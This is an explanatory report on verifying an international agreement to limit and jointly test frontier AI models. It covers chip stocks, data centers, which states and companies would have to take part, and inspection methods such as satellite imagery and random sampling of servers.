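# Who must take part for an international AI agreement to be verified and its models jointly tested

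## What has to be checked, and who holds the evidence

An international agreement on AI would bind several states to common rules for developing or using the most powerful AI models. Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, using evidence that does not depend on that party's word. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons provide for it. Nothing comparable exists for advanced AI as of December 2026. Researchers have written detailed proposals and tried out a few pieces of the technology, but there is no inspectorate, and no state has opened its AI data centers to one.

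Most of the research is about which techniques would work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, describes more than twenty techniques but does not address which organizations should carry them out. Yet nearly every technique needs somebody to open a building, hand over a record or submit a model for testing. Who must help depends first on what has to be checked.

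### Why rivals would want checks

Two governments may both worry that a coming AI model could, for example, help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Each would prefer that both sides test such models before release. But if only one tests, it loses time and still faces the danger, since its rival's model can do the same harm. So each has a reason to cheat on a testing agreement or stay out of it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it.

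*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual lesson from repeated versions of the game, that cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again and each can tell when the other has cheated. Verification provides that knowledge. It also deters cheating by governments that expect to be caught, and it lets an honest government prove that it is complying, which is why a state might accept inspectors on its own soil.

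States do not always insist on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States were stricter about chemical weapons, and agreed to a convention only after negotiators had solved the verification problem, which took decades. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a fleet under construction. Harack and colleagues expect AI agreements to need robust checks, since governments may come to see a rival's secret violation as an unacceptable danger. AI is also much harder to observe than a warship. A satellite image can reveal a data center but shows almost nothing about what the computers inside are calculating.

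### Chips, buildings and power

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation that AI chips perform. Data and algorithms are files that a person can carry across a border in a pocket, while chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues base their case for verification on this difference.

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to this unit by their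 peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's best guess is that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. Its counts are estimates, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

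Developers use these chips in bulk to train and run models. To train a model, the chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training a leading model takes place in data centers, as does most of the work of running it for users. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings close together, with a common owner or operator and with hardware specialized for AI. The largest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest by power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares this with the whole city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average.

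Large AI data centers are hard to build unnoticed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database compiled largely from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, even though Epoch had no power to enter the buildings.

### An example rule

The amount of hardware needed to violate a rule depends on the rule. One rule can serve as the example for every party: no developer may deploy a model trained with more than 10^27 operations (the training threshold) until the model has passed a joint evaluation. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros. A joint evaluation is testing by bodies from several countries, with methods and results that all of them accept.

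The rule is invented but close to real proposals. Baker and colleagues use a similar one as an illustration. It requires developers to test frontier models for their usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them set a threshold for training, and two of those set it at 10^27 operations, though they would ban anything larger outright. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 operations.

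A rough sum shows what 10^27 operations involve. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a real training run achieves 40% of that. The run then needs about 29 million chip-days, or 290,000 chips for 100 days. An Epoch AI researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave at least 200,000 chips for a run of this size, which fits. Colossus 2 could finish in under a month. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with some 81,000 H100-equivalents by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), would need about a year. A secret hall with 10,000 would need eight years, and by then the model would be long out of date. (Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times.)

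However, developers can divide one training run among several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a state determined to cheat would probably do this, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site. By the same calculation, it would take nearly sixty such sites to reach the threshold in 100 days. The conspiracy would be large, but none of the buildings would stand out. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centers.

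### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to show that it has kept the rules, and the verifier checks whether it has. The prover first declares which large stocks of chips it owns and what it has used them for, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The verifier must then establish four things.

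1. Did the declared work happen as declared? A developer might report 8 × 10^26 operations for a model that took twice as many, or give the testers a tamer model than the one it deploys.
2. Do the declared models have the properties that the rule requires? Here that means a pass in the joint evaluation for every deployed model above the threshold. A perfectly honest declaration can still reveal a violation.
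3. Is all use of the known data centers accounted for? An operator might report a month of ordinary service to customers while a third of its chips train something else.
4. Is the list of data centers and chip stocks complete, with nothing hidden?

Four times yes leaves no room for a large violation, because declared computing has followed the rule and there is no undeclared computing, at known sites or anywhere else. In practice each answer comes with some doubt, and a cheat will choose the question on which detection is least likely. If a verifier would catch nine violations in ten on the first three questions and two in ten on the fourth, its real chance of catching a careful cheat is about two in ten. Better sensors in the known data centers would not raise it. (Baker and colleagues add a complication: small violations under several questions could add up to a large one.)

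A developer that only has to show that one named model passed its evaluation before release needs to satisfy the verifier on just the first two questions. But the example rule covers every model above the threshold, including undeclared ones, so the verifier has to account for all large-scale computing.

| Question | Who holds the evidence | Who could stand in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work happened as declared | The developer (weights, code, training data) and the data center's operator (records of use) | Nobody for the files; once it has them, a verifier can repeat samples of the work |
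| 2. Models have the required properties | The developer, which controls access to the model | Nobody for full access; for the testing, another competent body that all sides accept |
| 3. Known data centers accounted for | The operator, and the host state that admits inspectors | In part: suppliers of monitoring hardware, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies |
| 4. Nothing hidden | Chip makers and sellers; host states, through building permits and electricity records | In part: satellite operators, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies |

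Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing what a company offers the public is not enough to answer the second question. Models used in secret, for instance for cyberattacks, never appear in a public product. A dishonest company might recognize the testers and serve them something else. Testers also cannot tell from a model's answers how the developer trained it.

The fourth question has the most possible substitutes, but they work worst in the cases that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably expose data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their large cooling plants. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one open-source classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten also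 cannot rule out that an owner who tries to conceal a site could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could reach 10^27 operations in less than ten months, so satellites are not enough for the example rule.

Sales and ownership records help more, but they are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million units in its world count to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave around a million untraced. If one owner held all of those, it could train a forbidden model in a month. The untraced chips are more likely spread among many small owners, but only better records from makers and sellers could establish that.

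### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the main techniques into six layers. Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so a regime that used several would not depend on any single layer.

1. On-chip security features: functions built into the AI chip keep a record of what it does.
2. Network taps: separate devices intercept the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration.
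3. Analog sensors: meters record physical traces such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to all the work done.
4. Whistleblower programs: protected channels let staff report violations.
5. Interviews: inspectors question personnel and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence: each state's agencies gather what they can, with or without consent.

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but how well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The three that rely on hardware could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues think a capable state could probably get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Some of that work is under way. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between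 a data center's computers and the outside world to gather raw evidence for the first and third questions.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term, because access can often replace technology. For example, if inspectors can enter a building and count the chips, the chips do not need to report their own location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot run continuously. If these assessments are right, an agreement in the next few years would depend heavily on which states and companies let inspectors in, especially where hardware alone cannot provide the evidence.

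### The test of an indispensable party

A party is indispensable if it holds evidence or access that no other party can supply well enough. This is the case if removing the party would leave at least one of the four questions without an answer that the remaining members would trust.

A company that sells satellite images fails the test, because others take similar pictures. The developer of a model above the threshold passes it, because nobody else has the weights and the training records. A testing institute is a less clear case, because its work is indispensable but another institute with the skill and the trust of both sides could replace it. What counts as "well enough" also depends on how sure the members want to be. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept, but a government that feared for its survival might want more.

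The test does not measure fairness. Leaving out a country without data centers, chip plants or AI developers would not make the example rule any harder to check. That country may still have an excellent claim to a say in rules that affect its people, and including it may make an agreement more legitimate.

Five roles help in applying the test:

- A state bound by the rule promises to keep it and answers for the companies under its laws.
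- A giver of access opens a building, a set of records or a model. This can be a host state, meaning one on whose territory AI data centers stand, or a company.
- A supplier of hardware designs or makes the chips or the monitoring devices.
- An inspector checks sites and records.
- A tester evaluates the models.

One body can fill several of these roles. Huawei designs Ascend chips and owns those at Horinger, so it both supplies hardware and gives access. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were bound by their arms treaties and inspected each other, whereas under the Non-Proliferation Treaty a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, carries out inspections. Malaysia could have only one role. An AI data center in Johor Bahru ranks fifth in the world by power on Epoch AI's list, so inspectors might need the Malaysian government's consent even under a deal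 that bound only the United States and China.

Some companies are indispensable even though they do not sign treaties. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American government can, in effect, sign on their behalf and pass laws that oblige them to cooperate, but it cannot itself produce the records of what their chips did last month. A verifier therefore needs both the government's authority and the companies' records to answer the third question.

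### What a kept rule leaves open

If the verifier gets a firm yes on all four questions, it knows that every deployed model above 10^27 operations passed the agreed evaluation. The evaluation may still have tested for the wrong dangers, and a model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations may still be harmful. Baker and colleagues say that verification can show compliance with a technical rule, but that whether the rule serves its purpose is a separate and unsolved problem.

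This problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because developers then need less compute to reach the same abilities, and a fixed threshold lets increasingly capable models through. States could lower the threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a violation would then require only a smaller site, which is harder to find. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the secret hall with 10,000 chips could reach it in less than ten months instead of eight years. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification is useful for overseeing the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

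## Which states must join, and how many can stay outside

A state must join if it could break the rule alone without the other members being able to tell. A state needs enough AI chips to break the example rule, so the training threshold largely determines which states must join.

### How many chips a violation takes

An H100 running at 40% of its peak rate performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Finishing a run at the example rule's threshold of 10^27 operations in that time therefore needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000, and a run of 10^24 needs 320, which would cost about $10 million at $30,000 a chip.

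The figure of 320,000 chips assumes a 90-day run. That many chips would make a violation quick and convenient, but smaller stocks are not automatically safe. A violator willing to wait about a year could do the same run with Horinger's 81,000.

Several companies each have more than 320,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio of power to compute, 320,000 H100-equivalents would need about 360 megawatts, nearly half of San Diego's average electricity use.

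The 320,000 units needed for a forbidden run are 1.6% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The percentage is lower now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million units that year. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept to that pace, companies will have sold another 33 million units in 2026, bringing the total above 50 million. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million in the third quarter, counting only those that Broadcom shipped. A forbidden run would take about 0.6% of that total, though the 50 million is an extrapolation and some of those chips will still be waiting for installation.

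### Where the chips are

The best public estimate of chips by country comes from customs records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines with domestic production figures in its database of AI chip imports, updated on November 12, 2026. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

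These percentages imply that the United States held about 14.4 million of the 20 million units, China 2 million and all other countries together 3.6 million. At most eleven of the other countries could have held 320,000 each, and only if the rest held almost none. The true number is probably well below eleven. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that even Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional powers in supercomputing, played only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. Malaysia could plausibly have reached 320,000 because it has a very large site in Johor Bahru.

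| Threshold (operations) | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Share of 20 million | Countries with enough at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 16% | United States |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 1.6% | United States, China, at most eleven others |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% | United States, China, an unknown number of others |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.0016% | Any country able to buy a few racks of chips |

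If the total stock grew to 50 million units and the other countries kept their 18% share, they would have 9 million units between them, and the maximum number of countries on the list would rise from eleven to twenty-eight.

China's total is the least certain of the large figures, because customs records are least reliable where someone has a reason to falsify them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. By the report's ratios, China had obtained another 1.2 million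 or so legally or from its own factories. Its total was therefore between 1.5 and 2.8 million, enough for five to nine simultaneous runs of 10^27 operations.

Other counts measure different things, and it's easy to mix them up:

- Epoch AI's database of data centers records individual sites, 86 of them by September 2026. It says what stands where, but it covers less than half of the world's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch's data on AI clusters, cautioned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, since they include only systems that somebody has verified.
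- Ownership figures, such as the 71% that five American companies hold, follow the company and ignore the location. Epoch AI notes that a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centers in another, and its ownership estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.
- Researchers at Oxford took a census of cloud regions, the locations in which cloud companies rent out computers. They found AI chips in 33 countries and chips suitable for training in 24.

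The Oxford census is the most useful of these for low thresholds, because it shows how widely the hardware has spread. But it records only whether a country has such chips for rent, so a country with a few hundred counts the same as one with a million, and a company's private cluster does not count. Some of the 24 countries surely have fewer than the 32,000 chips required to reach 10^26 operations, and a country outside the census could have more.

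### Why the United States and China are indispensable

The United States must join for an agreement to be worth verifying. At the end of 2025 it had enough chips for about 45 simultaneous runs at the threshold. It is also home to the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and only they can supply their weights and training records.

China had enough chips for about six training runs. If it stayed out, the other members could still photograph the Horinger data center from orbit and estimate its size, but not find out what China was training there. The American government would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma, testing its own side's models with no assurance about China's. If the United States stayed out, China would be in the same position, facing a much larger stock of chips.

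One might object that China is falling too far behind to matter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. He also says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under American licenses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

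These figures measure China's share, but the rule sets an absolute number of operations. China's existing chips can reach 10^27 operations no matter how many chips America buys. Horinger alone could complete a run of 10^26 in about five weeks. The threshold would have to be far higher before China dropped off the list, and even 10^28 would not keep it off for long, because China could complete a run of that size in about five months using every chip it had at the end of 2025.

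### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

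*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives the date as "in November". Neither mentions inspections, declarations or access to models. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders ended their summit without a formal AI agreement.

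The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it still has no stated rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

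It is unclear whether the November round took place. A week before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date. The presidents met two days later and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to the official Chinese account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

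None of this is verification. An incident channel carries only what a government decides to report, so it would not reveal a forbidden training run that a government was hiding. The military pledge includes no way to check compliance. The channel could still be valuable for preventing misunderstandings. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

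Sharing testing methods comes closest to what the example rule requires, because both sides must accept the methods used in a joint evaluation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. Bessent has put pre-release checks on the agenda, but China's public summary does not list them.

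### Can the operator's home state replace the host state?

A study of 775 data centers outside the United States found that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment value. If the American government could answer for those data centers, an agreement might need fewer host states.

That leaves roughly half to operators from other countries. If the same split applied to the 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, companies beyond the reach of American corporate law would operate about 1.9 million of them, enough for nearly six runs at the threshold. This estimate is crude because investment in data centers is a poor guide to how many AI chips they contain. The American share could be higher for AI chips, because American companies own so many of them.

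The home state can do only part of the verification, even for the American half. It can order a company to hand over usage records from a site in Malaysia, which helps answer the verifier's first and third questions. But it cannot send inspectors to the site without Malaysia's permission, and it has no say over what local companies build nearby.

Other states may also distrust records supplied by a company's home state. If China wants to know whether an American company is breaking the rule at a site abroad, relying on records the American government collected from that company is close to taking that government's word for it. China would want its own inspectors, or neutral ones, to look at the machines, and only the host state can let them in. The home state is therefore a useful second source, but it can't easily replace the host when the home state's companies are under suspicion.

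The user of the chips may be neither their owner nor a local company. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic could reach 10^27 operations there in a little over three months without owning any of the chips. Both companies are American, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely, so they can be in a different country from the machines.

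The American government already treats renting computing power abroad as a way around its controls. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported, the Commerce Department restricted chips for overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. An international agreement would face the same problem, because a developer from a member state could rent chips in a non-member state, where inspectors would have no access. Members could forbid their companies to do this, but to check compliance they would need records from the foreign operator or help from its government.

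### A small core or nearly everyone

There are two broad answers to how many states an agreement needs, and they start from different thresholds.

The first option is a small core of members with a high compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^27 operations, the members would be the United States, China and the few host states with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. This group could negotiate faster than the whole world and could partly monitor the states outside it. A country would need about 360 megawatts of data centers to complete a forbidden training run in 90 days, and satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. The members would not know what the country was computing, but they would know it had the capacity for such a run, and they could either press it to join or stop selling it chips.

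The second approach is near-universal membership with a low threshold. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement of this kind. It would start from a coalition led by the United States and China and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move into monitored facilities. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, which leaves a wide margin for algorithms to improve.

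A lower threshold provides that margin but requires more states to take part. Since 320 chips can complete a run of 10^24 operations in 90 days, any of nearly 200 states could host a violation, as could many companies and universities. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, those chips need less than half a megawatt, too little for a satellite to detect. One state staying outside can then matter as much as China staying outside would under the higher threshold. A low threshold therefore depends less on how many states sign than on tracking chips after they leave the factory, which requires the cooperation of the countries that make them.

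Supporters of a small core also count on controlling the supply of chips to deal with states that refuse to join. American export controls have slowed China down, but the chips smuggled past them would be enough for two runs of 10^27 operations by Epoch AI's median estimate, and five by its upper estimate. Controls might work better against most other outsiders, which would have less money and fewer front companies than China. Still, it would be hard to keep 320,000 chips from a determined buyer when the world buys tens of millions a year.

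The politics of late 2026 favor a small core, at least on the American side. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China is willing to keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These positions are compatible if the two countries agree on the checks between themselves first and invite others later, but not if China insists that the UN write the rules.

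On the numbers alone, the small core fits the example rule better, and perhaps a dozen governments would be enough to verify compliance. However, the core would grow over time. A threshold of 10^24 seems impossible to verify without nearly all governments.

### Why the list of necessary states grows

If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 320,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 36,000 in two years. To keep covering models of that ability, the members would have to lower the threshold by nearly a full row in the table, which would raise the number of host states from a handful to perhaps dozens. If they left the threshold alone, they would not need the new members, but models of that ability could be trained without being covered.

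Growth in the world's stock of chips also tends to increase the number of states that must join. With that stock roughly tripling each year and the number of chips needed for a given ability falling to a third, the share of the world's chips needed would shrink about ninefold a year. Countries that can safely be left out at the signing could become necessary within one or two years. An agreement could prepare for this by letting members sell more than a certain number of chips only to states that have accepted the checks.

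Open-weight models increase the number of countries that could reach the threshold, because anyone with suitable hardware can train a published model further. Suppose a public model was trained with 8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold. A developer in a country outside the agreement could bring it to 10^27 by adding 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take only about 64,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. The maximum number of other countries with enough chips would rise from eleven to fifty-six. Members should count the original training toward the total so that the agreement covers the model, but this would not help them find out that the model exists.

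Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a country with a modest data center can deploy whatever others have released. If testers find a dangerous ability after the weights are public, nobody can recall them, however many states have joined the agreement. Testing therefore has to happen before publication, in the country where the developer works. The states that matter most for this are those with developers able to train such models and willing to publish them.

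Finally, a developer could spread training over many sites. The count of eleven countries assumes that each would act alone, within its own borders. But if one developer rented chips in sixteen countries with 20,000 H100-equivalents each, together they could supply a run of 10^27 operations. Slow connections between distant sites would make the run somewhat less efficient. If the developer kept each hall to the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart warn of, satellites would probably miss the halls too. This would not require the sixteen governments to conspire, which they are unlikely to do. Each would see only a foreign customer renting an unremarkable number of chips, and none would have promised to ask what the chips were for.

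## What a host state must let inspectors do

A host state would first have to identify the AI chips on its territory and report them to the other members. Those members would check the list against satellite images, power use and intelligence, then send inspectors to count the chips and examine a sample. The inspectors would leave seals and measuring devices in place, and could return at short notice if something looked wrong. Most of these steps have precedents in nuclear and chemical weapons control, and the United States already uses on-site inspections to enforce its export controls.

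### Declaring sites and chips

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the most detailed plan for a declaration. It gives each member 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the chips' location, number, type and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Members update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

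The deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues' timetable has the authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, but the smallest ones only in the second year. The example rule does not need to cover clusters that small. If hosts had to declare everything above 1,000 H100-equivalents, a violator who kept each cluster just below that size would need about 290 of them to reach 10^27 operations in 100 days.

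Even the American government has no list of the AI chips each data center holds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to enforcing American export controls, notes that the government's files show what companies have shipped over the years, not what a building contains today. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventories, though certain approved data centers abroad must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A host state would need a law requiring every large operator to do the same and to admit inspectors. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

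### Checking the list from outside

Other members can check much of the list without entering the country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify large flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Epoch AI's researchers also need permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's compute, according to the group's *Methodology*.

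Images are a useful check on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images for two sites, Khazna's data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. But its guidelines are based mostly on American sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. In hot countries such as the Emirates, operators may put the substation indoors, and a smaller data center inside an existing building may have no visible signature.

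At this stage the host mainly has to avoid obstructing monitoring. Scher and colleagues borrow a clause from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses that bars members from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, and they add a ban on deliberate concealment. They also expect states to share electricity data, which is less sensitive than most intelligence. Inspectors could use these records to decide where to look, but not for much else. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, and cite a 2023 estimate that some 500 data centers worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 megawatts. A hidden AI cluster of that size would therefore look like an ordinary customer in the electricity data.

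According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency relied heavily on visits to individual facilities in its early years, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. It has since judged each state on a broad range of information. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centers would run the same risk of missing secret ones, however thorough its visits were.

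### Counting and sampling

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator prepares for a visit by sending the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors count the chips, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the inventory, take photographs and record any discrepancies. They should pick some entries from the inventory and look for the machines, which reveals chips that have left the building. They should also pick some machines from the floor and look for them in the inventory, which reveals chips that nobody declared.

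Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that 5% of the servers on a list are misdeclared, for example because they are missing or contain different chips. The probability that 59 randomly chosen servers are all declared correctly is 0.95^59, or about 0.05, so 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared server. The number of checks is the same for a list of ten thousand servers as for a list of a million.

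What 5% amounts to does depend on the size of the site. For a data center as large as Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents in servers of equal capacity, the figures are:

| Share of servers misdeclared | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | H100-equivalents involved | Time they need for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 110,000 | 9 months |
| 5% | 59 | 55,000 | 17 months |
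| 1% | 299 | 11,000 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,100 | 72 years |

Inspectors can therefore base the number of checks on the violation they want to detect. At this site, 59 checks would probably expose a diversion big enough for a forbidden run within a year and a half, so doing 2,995 would make little sense. For a whole country, the number depends on how many chips it has. A 90-day run takes 320,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 16% of China's chips at the end of 2025 but only 2.2% of America's. Inspectors drawing from each country's full list would need 18 checks in China and 134 in the United States. The American government would have to accept many more visits than the Chinese government for the same assurance, and might consider that unfair.

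The calculation assumes that inspectors draw at random from the whole list and that the operator learns of their choice too late to prepare. If they take all 59 servers from one building, the result covers only that building. A clean result means that a host with 5% of its servers misdeclared would have had only about a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the host is 95% likely to be honest.

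The weakest assumption is that inspectors will recognize a misdeclared server when they see one. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels to stand in for servers that had already left. If inspectors recognized such replicas only half the time, 59 checks would have a 78% chance of finding one, and getting back to 95% would take 119 checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. The strongest confirmation would be a signed message from the running chip, but obtaining one depends on the chip's designer.

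Some hosts will want fewer foreign inspectors on site. Inspectors could instead direct a live video tour, which is cheaper but easier for the host to stage. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that an inspectorate could pick a few chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby office. Nobody has tried this for chips, but it should not disrupt a data center much, since operators of one American fleet of 1,056 chips were already replacing about 0.45% a year because of failures.

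### What the inspectors leave behind

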